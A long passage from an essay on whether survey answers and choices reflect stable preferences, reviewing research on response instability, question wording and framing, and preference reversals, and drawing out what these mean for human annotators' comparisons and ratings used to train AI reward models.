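The most informed people come fairly close to the predicted values. The least informed fall far short, and even 25 questions do not reveal a very steady economic outlook among them. Their outlook may have changed over the four years, or they may not have had a single outlook that connected the 25 subjects. The panel had only 534 people, so each fifth is small, but the gap is too wide for sample size alone to explain.

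A rise in stability after averaging also doesn't prove that the instability came from measurement error. Freeder and colleagues model a person's answer as her true attitude plus three kinds of noise: from the measurement, from whichever reasons she happens to think of, and from not knowing which positions belong to which political side. Averaging shrinks all three. If an annotator gives different answers because she thinks about accuracy in one comparison and tone in the next, averaging her answers will produce a steadier score even though nothing was wrong with the questions.

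### A general lean or a view on each question

A person's average answer across ten questions about the economy can be steady even if none of the individual answers is. Suppose someone has a mild, lasting preference for less government. When asked about rent control, health insurance or taxes on the rich, she starts from that preference and adds whatever else occurs to her that day. Her average will barely move from year to year, but she will still support rent control in one interview and oppose it in another.

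In the worked example, a single question has a reliability of .40, so even a perfect measure of the general lean would account for only 40 percent of the variation in answers to any one question. Averaging improves the measurement of the lean but doesn't make the answer about rent control any less noisy.

Averaging can also hide a stable opinion on a specific issue. A man who generally favours less government may have always supported rent control because he grew up in a rent-controlled flat. This view counts as a deviation from the general pattern in his economic score, and with enough other questions it will barely affect the score. A stable score is therefore evidence of a stable general outlook, but it doesn't show whether people have settled views on the particular items.

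This matters for AI training because a comparison between two outputs is much more like a single item than a scale. The annotator chooses between two particular goldfish poems, or says whether a particular answer is harmful. If she judges hundreds of pairs, a developer may be able to estimate that she generally likes short replies or dislikes evasive ones. Even if that estimate is accurate, it might not be enough to predict which of two particular answers she would prefer if she saw them again next month.

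### Who holds steady views

If vague questions caused the instability, they should affect everyone, but if people lacked opinions, informed people should give steadier answers than uninformed people. Erikson called this comparison "the key issue of the controversy", and Freeder and colleagues recount that it produced mixed results for decades. Achen, Erikson, and Ansolabehere's team each found little difference in stability between sophisticated and unsophisticated people. Others found differences, but often not large ones.

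Freeder and colleagues argue that these studies measured the wrong kind of knowledge. Knowing how long a Senate term lasts does not help anyone decide about health insurance. They looked at whether people knew which positions go with which party, what Converse had called knowledge of "what goes with what". They used surveys that ask respondents to place themselves and the candidates or parties on the same scale, and counted a respondent as knowing the positions on an issue if she put the two sides in the right order at both interviews.

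One analysis of an ANES panel from 1972 to 1976 combined four economic questions, about taxes on the rich, guaranteed jobs, health insurance and aid to minority groups. Scores from the two interviews had a correlation of .88 among people who placed the presidential candidates correctly on all four questions, and .36 among people who placed them correctly on none. General political knowledge made much less difference, with correlations of .57 in the least knowledgeable fifth and .67 in the most knowledgeable. Only 8 percent of people placed the candidates correctly on every question, and 35 percent did so on none. Across six American and British panels with four-question scales, the correlations averaged .82 for people with all placements correct and .34 for people with none correct.

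A comparison of correlations can mislead if one group has more varied opinions than the other. Suppose errors have a variance of 1 in both groups, but real attitudes have a variance of 3 among the informed and 1 among the uninformed. The same question then has a reliability of .75 among the informed and .50 among the uninformed, even though the amount of error is the same. Informed people did have more extreme scores in these panels. Freeder and colleagues therefore also measured how often people stayed on the same side of an issue and how far they moved along the scale, and found the same pattern.

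The same respondent was about 12 percentage points more likely to stay on one side of an issue when she knew the parties' positions on it than when she did not. Her age, education and general attentiveness to surveys cannot explain this difference, because they were the same for both issues.

The measurement-error account does not easily explain these results or two others that Freeder and colleagues cite. A single question about party identification gives answers as stable as a 25-question policy scale, and political elites answer much more consistently than the public when both get identical questions. Wording alone seems unlikely to produce these differences, but vagueness may still contribute. Someone who knows that one party wants private companies to run the power stations can work out what a question about "things like electric power" means. Someone who doesn't know this has to guess.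 In that case, the error comes from the combination of the question and the person, as Converse's remark about reliability implied.

Freeder and colleagues add that knowledge alone did not make people's answers stable. On most issues, people who knew their party's position but disagreed with it at the first interview went on to give very unstable answers. The exceptions were mostly "easy" issues, such as abortion, marijuana and women's rights, on which people can have a firm reaction without following the policy debate. The researchers think many voters adopt their party's views, though they acknowledge that some choose a party because of an issue they already care about.

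This part of the evidence is weaker than it looks. A Democrat who has always agreed with her party about health insurance might tick the wrong box at the first interview. She would then count as disagreeing with her party, and when she answered correctly the next time, she would appear to have changed her mind. Any group selected for disagreeing at the first interview will contain people like her, so it will look less stable than it is.

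Freeder and colleagues use the correlations and the number of people at each level of knowledge to estimate that 25–50 percent of Americans have at least moderately stable views on policy, which they define as a correlation of .70 or more. Counting only people who also agree with their party lowers the range to 20–40 percent. The first range is safer, given the problem with selecting on disagreement. In Britain the share fell from about 60 percent in the mid-1990s to about 40 percent later in the decade, as the differences between the parties narrowed. So a person's opinion may be stable at one time and not at another, depending on how clearly politicians present the choice.

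Freeze and Montgomery (2015), in *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, are more optimistic. They reanalysed panels from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s and found surprising stability in all three periods and many policy areas, among both sophisticated and unsophisticated people. Their method, a form of factor analysis, estimates a person's preference in an issue area from what her answers to several questions have in common, so it is better suited to finding a stable outlook than a stable opinion on one proposal. They also divided people by sophistication, which Freeder and colleagues consider a poor substitute for knowing the parties' positions. These differences make the two studies easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest.

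### Which attitudes hold steady

Immigration is a useful case because many researchers expect opinions about it to change. Kustov and colleagues reviewed 97 articles on these attitudes and found that three-quarters assumed, openly or implicitly, that they are flexible. They then examined nine panels from the United States and Europe, several of which spanned the 2008 financial crisis, the refugee crisis or the Brexit referendum.

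Five of the panels asked more than one question about immigration. Between the first and last interviews, answers to single questions correlated at .51 to .71 on average, depending on the panel, and scales that combined the questions correlated at .72 to .81. The longest of the five panels interviewed Dutch people from 2008 to 2017, using six questions on subjects such as asylum and cultural diversity. Its scale correlated at .72 over the nine years. The researchers estimate the scale's reliability at about .80, and dividing .72 by .80 gives a true stability of roughly .90, which is very high for such a long period.

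Fifty-eight percent of the Dutch respondents gave the same answer after one year, and 50 percent did after nine. If people had faced the same independent chance of a lasting change every year, fewer than 1 percent would have kept their original answer throughout. Kustov and colleagues take this as evidence against the nonattitudes account, but Converse's model also predicts that consistency hardly falls over time. Their comparison of different groups is more persuasive. The scale correlated at .78 among Dutch people who said they were very interested in both politics and the news, and still at .70 among everyone else. Age made more difference, with a correlation of .54 for people under 30 and .75 for everyone else, which fits the theory that people form their political outlook in early adulthood.

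These results concern people's overall view of immigration, and the researchers say they did not study attitudes to particular policies. Their statistical model fitted well only after they allowed errors on the same question to correlate from one interview to the next. They interpret this correlation as people repeating the same mistake, but it could also mean that some people have lasting opinions on the specific question. For example, a man who is wary of immigration in general might always have wanted to make asylum easier to obtain, and that view would count as error in the model.

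The most recent of these studies, *Measurement error when surveying issue positions* (2025), did look at specific proposals. About 3,200 people in Finland rated ten proposals from good to bad twice, on average ten days apart. The researchers varied whether the scale had five or eleven points and which end came first, so they could estimate how much of the variation in answers came from the format and how much from people's positions on the issues.

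On average, 76 percent of the variation reflected people's positions and 23 percent was random error. The format of the scale and the tendency to approve of whatever comes first together accounted for about 1 percent, so clumsy response scales were not the main cause of instability here. The random error could come from ambiguous statements, careless answers or a lack of opinion, and the study does not separate these. The interviews were also days apart, so the 76 percent may include views that people formed at the first interview and remembered at the second.

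The figure varied across the ten proposals. It was above 80 percent for questions about the European Union, beef, gay people and prison, and below 70 percent for questions about corporations and digitalisation. On corporations, it was 73 percent for people highly interested in politics and 60 percent for everyone else.

The older American panels show a similar ordering. Party identification is again the most stable, usually with a correlation of .75 to .85 between interviews, and Freeder and colleagues found moderately stable views on abortion and school busing even among people who did not know where the parties stood. Answers to a single question can be stable if it concerns a familiar group or a moral issue, while answers to a question about economic policy may be unstable even if the respondent has a settled economic outlook.

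These averages hide large differences between people. Converse called the people who have a real opinion on a subject its "issue public", and tried to estimate the size of this public for each of his eight policy questions. None included a clear majority of the electorate, and the one for power and housing included less than 20 percent. The publics overlapped more than chance would produce, but not enough to divide the country into people who had opinions on everything and people who had none. Someone might have firm views on race but be indifferent to foreign aid, or the reverse.

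## Why do wording, order and framing change the answer?

Converse and his critics compared people's answers to the same question at different times. Researchers can also split a sample at random, give each half a different version of a question on the same occasion and compare the totals. The random split makes preferences in the two halves nearly the same, so a large gap between their answers must come from the questions. This comparison does not identify the people who would have answered differently, because each person heard only one version.

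In these experiments, researchers change the wording, the order of the questions or options, or the way they describe the same outcomes.

### Words, order and frames

In December 1983, interviewers asked half of a sample of Americans whether the United States should "allow public speeches against democracy" and the other half whether it should forbid them. *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects* (Krosnick and Schuman, 1988) reports that 37 percent would not allow the speeches, but only 19 percent would forbid them. Changing one phrase in the General Social Survey produced a larger gap in the mid-1980s. Between a fifth and a quarter of Americans said the country spent too little on "welfare", while nearly two-thirds said it spent too little on "assistance to the poor".

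An earlier question can have just as large an effect. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) describes a Cold War experiment that asked Americans whether the United States should let in communist reporters. In one half of the sample, 37 percent were willing. Interviewers first asked the other half whether Russia should let American reporters in, which most people favoured, and 73 percent of that half were then willing to admit the communist reporters.

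The order of the options matters too. Krosnick and Schuman had interviewers ask whether American oil would run out in about 15 years or still be plentiful in 25. Fifteen percent of people chose "run out" when they heard it first, and 28 percent when they heard it last. People reading a list tend to favour the early options instead. In 1984, 66 percent of Americans named honesty among the three most desirable qualities in a child when it was third on a printed card of thirteen, and 48 percent when it was eleventh.

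The best-known framing experiment described the same outcomes in two ways. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, with a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent took the certain option. Another group chose between 400 certain deaths and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, with a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent took the certain option, although its outcome was the same as in the first group. The Many Labs project repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and in 2014 reported the same effect at about half the original size.

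### Reasons that come to mind

Zaller and Feldman proposed a model that explains both these effects and response instability. Its basic unit is a consideration, a reason that comes to mind for favouring one side of an issue. Someone asked about defence spending might think of waste at the Pentagon or a threat from abroad.

The model has three assumptions. Most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues. When they hear a question, they recall only some of these, partly by chance, though they are more likely to recall ones they have thought about recently. They then choose an option by averaging the considerations they recalled. A person who seldom thinks about the subject may recall only one consideration and answer from that.

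Zaller and Feldman drew on the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild's long interviews with 28 people about equality. One of them, Vincent Sartori, could not decide whether the government should guarantee incomes. He thought most rich people did not deserve their wealth, but he was also angry at people who claimed welfare and refused to work. On Zaller and Feldman's account, he has many opinions relevant to the question but no settled answer to it. Converse might have put him among the people with no opinion, and the measurement-error school would have looked for a fixed opinion behind his answers.

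If recall depends partly on chance, the same person will sometimes answer the same question differently. If it also depends on what she has just heard, the wording and the earlier questions will push many people's answers in the same direction. People who have just said that Russia should admit American reporters have fairness in mind when they decide whether America should admit communist reporters. The word "welfare" may remind people of cheats, while "the poor" may remind them of people in need.

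### Three reasons out of ten

Suppose a woman has six reasons to support a policy and four to oppose it, all equally important to her and equally easy to recall. Each time she is asked, she recalls three at random and goes with the majority. Of the 120 possible sets of three, 80 contain at least two reasons in favour, so she supports the policy two-thirds of the time. The chance that she gives the same answer in two separate interviews is (2/3)² + (1/3)², or about 56 percent, even though her views haven't changed.

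Now suppose an earlier question reminds her of one reason against the policy. She recalls that reason and two others, and supports the policy only if both of the others are in favour. The probability that she supports it is therefore 15/36, or about 42 percent. If the question had reminded her of a reason in favour instead, the probability would have been 83 percent.

| Reasons she recalls | Supports the policy | Same answer in two interviews | Supports it after a reminder of one reason against |
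|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 67% | 56% | 42% |
| Five | 74% | 61% | 60% |
| Seven | 83% | 72% | 76% |
| Nine | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The more reasons she recalls, the steadier her answer becomes and the less a reminder affects it. A neighbour who has nine reasons for the policy and one against, and who recalls three of them each time, would always support it, with or without the reminder. If the model is right, wording and order should mainly affect people with mixed views.

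In a 1989 study that Zaller and Feldman cite, Roger Tourangeau and his colleagues found that earlier questions moved the answers of people who said they had mixed feelings about an issue and that it was very important to them. The average shift was 19 percentage points, ranging from 4 on abortion to 36 on defence spending. Other people's answers did not shift.

### What people said they were thinking

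Zaller and Feldman begin by showing that people's answers are unstable over time. In January and June 1980, interviewers asked the same Americans how hard the country should try to get along with Russia and whether the government should cut services to save money. The researchers grouped answers on a seven-point scale into two sides and a middle, plus "unsure". On questions like these, only 45 to 55 percent of people gave the same answer both times, and about 30 percent would have done so by chance. Only about 13 percent switched sides on Russia and about 10 percent on services. The other changes were to or from the middle or "unsure".

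To find out what people were recalling, the researchers used a survey of 457 people in May 1987, 360 of whom were interviewed again in June. The questions covered job guarantees, government services and aid to Black Americans. Half the respondents answered each question in the usual way and then described what had gone through their minds. The other half heard each question and said what its main phrases brought to mind before answering. Coders classified each remark by the side of the issue it favoured.

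Depending on the issue, 36 to 48 percent of people who explained themselves afterwards showed some conflict, compared with about 75 percent of those who talked first. A single comment such as "that's a tough question" was enough to count as conflict, but many people clearly had something to say for both sides.

People's remarks also correlated with their answers, at about .70 on average when they spoke after answering and .40 when they spoke before. Zaller and Feldman attribute most of the difference to coding errors, which were more common when people spoke first. But people who have just given an answer may also think up reasons to justify it, so .40 is the safer estimate.

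People whose remarks in the two interviews all favoured one side should have given steadier answers, and they did. On job guarantees, 91 percent of them repeated their answer after a month, compared with 50 percent of people whose remarks were evenly split. But the evenly split group had only seven people, and the comparison has the same weakness as the correlations. Someone who changes sides and explains her answer each time will make conflicting remarks even if the remarks had nothing to do with her choice. Among people who made their remarks before answering, the corresponding figures were 88 and 63 percent, which is a smaller difference but better evidence for the model.

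Conflict within a single interview hardly predicted whether a person's answers would change between interviews. One teacher insisted in May that schools were in crisis and the government had to spend more. A month later the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools. The teacher showed no sign of doubt in either interview. Asking people whether they feel torn would miss someone like this, because only one side came to mind at a time.

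If people answer unsteadily because they recall too little, talking about the question first should make their answers steadier, but this prediction failed. Among less politically aware people, answers on job guarantees correlated at .68 over the month in the usual format and at .45 when people had talked first. The comparison is not fair, because only the usual format explicitly offered a way to decline. In that format, 38 percent of the less aware gave no opinion, against 4 percent in the other, so the .68 correlation leaves out many people with weak views. Still, more politically aware people did not become consistently steadier either.

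Zaller and Feldman suggest that asking people to discuss an issue brings to mind reasons that are easy to put into words and crowds out feelings. They cite experiments by Timothy Wilson and his colleagues in which people's attitudes became worse predictors after people explained the reasons for those attitudes. If this is correct, the model's third assumption still holds, since people answered from what was on their minds. But the table above would be wrong about the benefits of recalling more, because it is based on the assumption that extra reasons are a fair sample of everything the woman cares about.

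### Do strong opinions resist rewording?

Survey researchers long assumed that people with firm convictions would give the same answer however the question was asked. Krosnick and Schuman tested this in 27 experiments in national telephone surveys between 1974 and 1984. After each question, they asked people how strongly they felt, how important the issue was to them or how certain they were. They then checked whether changing the wording, order or format had less effect on people who reported strong attitudes.

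Overall, people with firmer views were not less affected by changes in question wording and order. They were less affected in 15 of 31 comparisons and more affected in the other 16. Changing "allow" to "forbid" shifted answers by 17 points among people who were very certain of their view and by 19 among people who found the issue difficult. In a repeat of the experiment that measured strength of feeling, the change shifted answers by 22 points among people with strong feelings and had no effect on the rest. In an early experiment on abortion, question order shifted answers by 10 points among people who were certain and 28 among those who were uncertain, but four later attempts failed to reproduce this result.

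Middle options were the one exception. When a question about penalties for marijuana use also offered "about the same as they are now", an additional 23 percent of people with weaker feelings chose it, compared with an additional 10 percent of those with strong feelings. Krosnick and Schuman think a middle option appeals less to people with strong attitudes because those attitudes are usually more extreme.

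Some of the results depend on how the effect is measured. In the oil experiment, the order of the options shifted uncertain people's answers by 18 percentage points and certain people's by 9, and a second experiment showed a similar ratio. Krosnick and Schuman count this as no difference. Very few of the certain people thought the oil would run out, so their percentage had less room to change, and the odds of giving that answer slightly more than doubled in both groups. The percentages are the better measure of how many answers will change, and by that measure certainty reduced the effect here, though it did not in most of the other experiments.

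The method may also have hidden real differences. A single question is a rough measure of how strong an attitude is, and people answered it just after hearing one of the two versions of the main question. Lavine, Huff and colleagues (1998), in *The Moderating Influence of Attitude Strength on the Susceptibility to Context Effects*, used several measures of strength, took them three weeks before varying the order of the questions, and found that strength did make a difference. This weakens the claim that conviction gives no protection, but it concerns question order and cannot explain the forbid/allow results.

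The considerations model suggests another reason for the weak results. A person can feel strongly about abortion and still have powerful reasons on both sides, and the people who shifted in Tourangeau's study were like this. People whose reasons mostly agree should be less likely to shift, but finding an issue important or being certain about it doesn't guarantee that agreement.

Work on stability over time supports this distinction. Luttrell, Petty and Briñol (2020), in *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability*, analysed a survey that asked 418 registered voters in Florida twice, a few months apart, whether they were pro-choice or pro-life. Seventy-five percent gave the same answer both times. People who were more certain gave steadier answers if their views were one-sided, but not if they had mixed feelings. In three earlier studies of students,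 among those with mixed views, the most certain had changed more than the rest. Luttrell and colleagues also note that some studies find that mixed feelings alone make answers less stable, while others find no relation. If conflicting considerations were the main cause of instability, the relation should be more consistent.

### When a new wording asks a new question

Some of these effects would appear even if everyone had fixed preferences and reported them perfectly. "Welfare" calls to mind particular programmes, so a person can, without contradiction, support helping the poor but oppose "welfare" because she thinks those programmes do it badly. Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz made a similar point about "forbid", in work that Krosnick and Schuman discuss. Refusing to allow something sounds milder than forbidding it, so someone moderately opposed to speeches against democracy may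 sincerely say no both to forbidding them and to allowing them.

A question can also give people information, as the party names did in the polls about the invented Public Affairs Act. In the 1960s, Americans were also more likely to support a real policy if the question mentioned that President Johnson favoured it. A question's position can change its meaning too. If an interviewer asks how happy people are and then how satisfied they are, many will assume the second question is about something different, since otherwise there would be no point in asking it.

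The disease problem is harder to explain this way, because the outcomes are the same by design. But "200 people will be saved" does not mention the other 400. A reader who takes it to mean "at least 200" is considering different outcomes than a reader who is told that 400 will die. This could explain part of the gap, although most people can probably infer that the other 400 will die.

Reordering the options is a cleaner test because every word stays the same. When Krosnick and Schuman changed the position of "stay as it is now" in a question about divorce laws, answers shifted by 7 or 8 points, much less than the 36 points in the reporters experiment. That larger shift may have come from people noticing a principle they cared about, in which case the 73 percent could be closer to their considered view than the 37 percent. A large shift is therefore not always strong evidence that people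 lack preferences.

### Answering as a social act

In the considerations model, an answer is still a report, even if the respondent has to put it together on the spot. *How We Do Things with Surveys* (2025) disputes this. It compares the model to an arcade claw machine pulling a prize from a jumble, and argues that respondents are taking part in a conversation and have aims of their own. The argument builds on the philosopher J. L. Austin's theory of speech acts, which holds that people use words to do things, such as greet or promise, as well as to describe the world.

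A respondent might answer to support her party, present herself as a good citizen or mock a question she finds insulting. After Republican leaders attacked postal voting in 2020, some Republicans who had voted by mail told researchers they had voted in person. People who falsely claim to have voted resemble real voters, for example in being more likely to have a degree, which suggests they know they are supposed to vote. *How We Do Things with Surveys* describes an experiment in which Velez and Liu (2025) showed people arguments against beliefs that were important to them. People became more entrenched in those beliefs when the argument was rude, but not when it was polite.

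When people's answers change, it is often hard to tell whether they are adjusting what they say to their audience or whether different things have come to mind. In 1986 a *New York Times* poll put President Reagan's approval among Black Americans at 37 percent, and a *Washington Post* poll soon afterwards put it at 23. The *Post* had used Black interviewers, who told people that they were taking part in a study of Black Americans' attitudes. Some people may have been unwilling to tell these interviewers that they approved of Reagan. Zaller and Feldman prefer the explanation that the introduction led people to think about Reagan's record from the standpoint of Black Americans, though the two percentages fit either explanation.

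One objection is that most people click through surveys quickly, without any strategy. *How We Do Things with Surveys* replies that people do not plan a greeting either, and that false answers follow clear social patterns. This shows that such answers occur, but not how common they are. The clearest cases concern voting and other facts that researchers can check against records, and there is no record of what someone really thinks about immigration. The paper itself says that reporting what one thinks is almost certainly the most important thing people do in surveys.

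It advises deciding what a question should ask people to do. Asking what they personally believe about immigration is different from asking what they would defend in public or what they would vote for, so different answers may be a finding rather than an error. The same ambiguity arises when an annotator rejects an AI output because she thinks a responsible person ought to. Her click does not show whether she was expressing her own ranking or supporting a norm.

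### When people hear both sides

Most framing experiments present one side of an issue, but in politics people usually hear at least two. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments on political framing, which often stresses one reason over another instead of just rewording the same outcome. Frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions overall, but small effects when people heard competing frames. They had negligible effects on behaviour.

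The woman with ten considerations shows why competition might have this effect. If one speaker reminds her of a reason for the policy and another reminds her of a reason against it, only her third reason is left to chance, and five of the eight remaining reasons are in favour. She then supports the policy 62.5 percent of the time, close to the original 67 percent. If only the first speaker had reminded her, her support would have risen to 83 percent, and if only the second had, it would have fallen to 42 percent.

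This works only if the two reminders are equally strong. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman (2007) ran experiments on urban growth and on an extremist group's right to hold a rally. The quality of the frames mattered more than how often people heard them. Someone who hears a good argument and a poor one may still form the same opinion as if she had heard only the good one.

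Adding a counterargument to a question tends to change answers more than just naming the opposing side. Krosnick and Schuman report that people answered almost identically whether interviewers asked if they would "favor" a law requiring a police permit to buy a gun or if they would "favor or oppose" it. But adding that the law might interfere too much with citizens' rights lowered support by 1 to 8 points, and a counterargument in a question about compulsory union membership changed answers by 6 to 12 points. The model can explain this, since the word "oppose" alone doesn't give people a reason.

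### Is a store of considerations a preference?

In one sense the woman in the example has a stable preference. Her ten reasons do not change, and over many neutral interviews she would support the policy two-thirds of the time. Zaller and Feldman accept that people's answers vary around a steady central tendency, as the measurement-error school had found, but they disagree with that school's description of the tendency as a "true attitude".

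Their reluctance is justified, because the tendency depends on the question as well as the person. The same ten reasons produce 42, 67 or 83 percent support, depending on what she has just heard. Defining her preference as the answer she would give with all ten reasons in mind, which is to support the policy, works only because the example gives every reason the same weight. Sartori knew his reasons on both sides but could not decide how to weigh them. In the 1987 survey, one woman gave similar conflicting reasons in both interviews and still changed her answer. The attempt to get people to recall more before answering did not make their answers steadier.

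People may also hold firm preferences that the model overlooks. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) still defended the core of the model, but thought his earlier book had neglected opinions that leaders cannot easily shape and that people may not express in surveys. For example, President Kennedy believed in 1963 that voters would remove him if South Vietnam fell to communism. Polls showed no such depth of feeling, but Zaller thinks Kennedy may well have been right. Surveys can also record opinions that matter little to the people who give them. Zaller cites work by Gabriel Lenz showing that many voters adopt their party leaders' positions in surveys but give them little weight when they vote.

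A person's considerations work as a preference when nearly all of them favor the same option, because any fair question will bring out the same ranking. On the three issues in the 1987 survey, only about a quarter of the people who talked first showed no conflict. Someone with conflicting reasons may hold them sincerely and for years, but she has no ranking of the options until she recalls some of those reasons and decides how much each one matters.

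## Are preferences formed in the act of choosing?

In the considerations model, a person already has her reasons and recalls a few of them when someone asks. Some psychologists go further and argue that the way she turns reasons into an answer also depends on the question. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, introduces this view with a story about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them and another calls them as they are, but the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic thinks the research on choice fits the third umpire's view best.

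A constructed preference is one that a person puts together while answering, from whatever the situation brings to mind. Slovic's account of how people do this draws on the psychologists John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson. Their "adaptive decision maker" chooses from a set of strategies, depending partly on the task, rather than consulting a master list of rankings. She may start from a number and adjust it, go by the most important feature, ignore whatever the options have in common, or look for an extra feature that makes one option clearly better. Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998), in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, attribute constructed preferences to limited mental capacity, which often leaves people without well-defined preferences to report.

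Slovic applies the theory to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. People may still have ready-made preferences about simpler things.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The theory grew partly out of experiments on gambling. In a study published in 1973, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people on the floor of a Las Vegas casino pairs of bets like this one:

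| | Win | Lose |
|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 12 chips, with a chance of 11/12 | 24 chips, with a chance of 1/12 |
| Long shot | 79 chips, with a chance of 2/12 | 5 chips, with a chance of 10/12 |

People were offered a safer bet and a long shot, each of which gained 9 chips on average, with a chip worth 25 cents. They first chose between the bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often, but they priced the long shot higher 88 percent of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87 percent priced the long shot higher. Psychologists call it a preference reversal when someone chooses one bet but puts a higher price on the other.

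Such a person can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose she values the long shot at $4 and the safer bet at $2.50, but prefers the safer bet when choosing between them. An experimenter could sell her the long shot for $4, let her swap it for the safer bet, then buy that bet from her for $2.50. She would have lost $1.50, and the experimenter could start again. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed that this "money pump" would work on people who stuck to their answers, and some people did stick to them.

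In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding. They listed thirteen possible flaws, including that the experimenters were psychologists, which might have made people behave oddly. They offered stronger incentives, let people say they were indifferent, checked for effects of order and income, and had economists run the sessions. To their surprise, the reversals persisted. Other economists raised the stakes or put the cash on a desk in front of people, and still found a substantial number of reversals.

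Random slips might explain some preference reversals, since people don't always repeat even a simple choice. *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017) tested this with 184 people and two bets, an 80 percent chance of £12 and a 25 percent chance of £50. Participants chose between the bets eight times and also valued each bet in two ways. In one, they chose repeatedly between the bet and various sure sums, and these choices gave an estimate of the sum at which they were equally likely to choose either. In the other, they moved a slider to the sum they thought was worth the same as the bet.

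| How the researchers valued the bets | Safer bet, average | Long shot, average | People whose values contradicted their usual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated choices against sure sums | £8.18 | £6.55 | 13 |
| Slider | £8.87 | £18.32 | 118 |

Of the 118 people who contradicted themselves with the slider, 117 usually chose the safer bet but valued the long shot more. Eighty-five of them valued the long shot at more than £12, the most the safer bet could pay, yet chose the safer bet all eight times. This pattern would be very unlikely if people had a single fixed preference and only made occasional mistakes.

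Each method gave consistent results on its own. People who put a high value on one long shot with the slider tended to do the same for another, with a rank correlation of .92. But the correlation between the slider value and the choice-based value of the same long shot was only .17. A researcher who used just one method would have had little reason to suspect a problem. Loomes and Pogrebna decline to say which method, if either, reveals the true preference.

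### Why the form of the answer matters

Slovic and his colleagues think the kind of answer people have to give affects what they pay attention to. Someone who has to name a sum of money probably starts from the prize and adjusts downwards for the odds, usually by too little. This inflates the price of a long shot more than that of a safer bet, because the long shot's prize is larger. When the researchers offered prizes that are harder to convert into a price, such as a cinema pass or a dinner for two, reversals fell from 41 to 24 percent. They also found reversals without gambling, when people compared a smaller payment in 18 months with a larger one in five years. About three-quarters chose the earlier payment, but about the same share put a higher price on the later one.

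When people choose between options, they seem to rely on the most important feature, perhaps because it gives them a reason that is easy to defend. In one problem about road safety, 67 percent of people chose a programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing, and filled in the value that would make the two programmes equally attractive. Judging by their figures, only 4 percent would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

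An earlier experiment by Slovic shows the same tendency within individuals. People adjusted pairs of options, such as two typists who differed in speed and accuracy, until they considered them equal. In a later session, they chose between the options they had matched. Someone who is indifferent should choose at random, but people tended to pick the option that was better on the more important feature.

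### When comparisons and ratings disagree

AI developers collect both comparisons and ratings, so a similar reversal could affect their data. Suppose an annotator reads two answers to a medical question. Answer A is very accurate but curt, while B is a little less accurate and much kinder. In this invented example, she always judges the two qualities the same way, but the task changes how much weight she gives to each:

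| | Accuracy | Kindness | Total if accuracy counts for 80 percent | Total if both count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 7.2 | 7.5 |

If comparing answers A and B side by side makes accuracy stand out, the rater chooses A. If she rates each answer separately and weighs their qualities equally, she rates B higher. A reward model trained on her comparisons would therefore rank the answers in the opposite order from one trained on her ratings. More data of either kind would only reinforce the ranking of the model trained on it. If the developer combined both kinds of data, the ranking could depend on how much of each there was.

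The gambling experiments do not show how often this happens with AI outputs. They may overstate the problem, because rating is different from pricing. In a 1968 study, Slovic and Lichtenstein found that people's choices between bets and their ratings of a bet's attractiveness both depended mainly on the odds, while the prices they put on bets depended mainly on the money. The road safety problem is a better guide to the risk, because it involved a trade-off between two unlike qualities. If one output is better in every respect, changing how much weight each quality gets cannot reverse the ranking.

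### Arbitrary values that fit together

People can also base a valuation on something irrelevant, then give later valuations consistent with the first. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, found this in six experiments with familiar products and simple experiences. In the best-known one, students wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars. They said whether they would pay that price for each of several products, and then named the most they would pay. The fifth of students with the highest digits offered about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest offered about $16. Yet nearly everyone offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball.

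The size of the effect is uncertain. In a study published in 2014, the economists Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated one of the other experiments and found a much weaker effect than the original.

MIT Media Lab's *Arbitrary Coherence in Behavioral Economics* summarises the theory behind these experiments, which is that a preference is easy to influence before a person's first decision and largely fixed afterwards. If so, a person could repeat an arbitrary first answer each time a researcher asks the question, and the researcher could mistake it for a settled preference.

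Arbitrary values do less harm if a developer needs only a ranking. Suppose one annotator happens to give the first output a 7 and judges the rest relative to it, while another starts with a 4. They can still put all the outputs in the same order, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores. But if the developer discards everything rated below 5, the first annotator's ratings will lead her to keep some outputs that the second's would lead her to discard. Any rule with a fixed cut-off, such as a limit on how harmful a reply may be, has this weakness.

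### Defending a choice they did not make

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues reported an experiment in which people chose between photographs of two faces. The experimenters sometimes secretly swapped the photographs, then asked people why they had chosen the face they had rejected. Wu (2026) recounts in *Aligning to Illusions* that people noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time, and that some gave detailed, confident reasons for a choice they had not made. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In a later survey on moral issues, people noticed between a third and a half of the changes to their answers, so they seem to hold opinions more firmly than preferences between unfamiliar faces.

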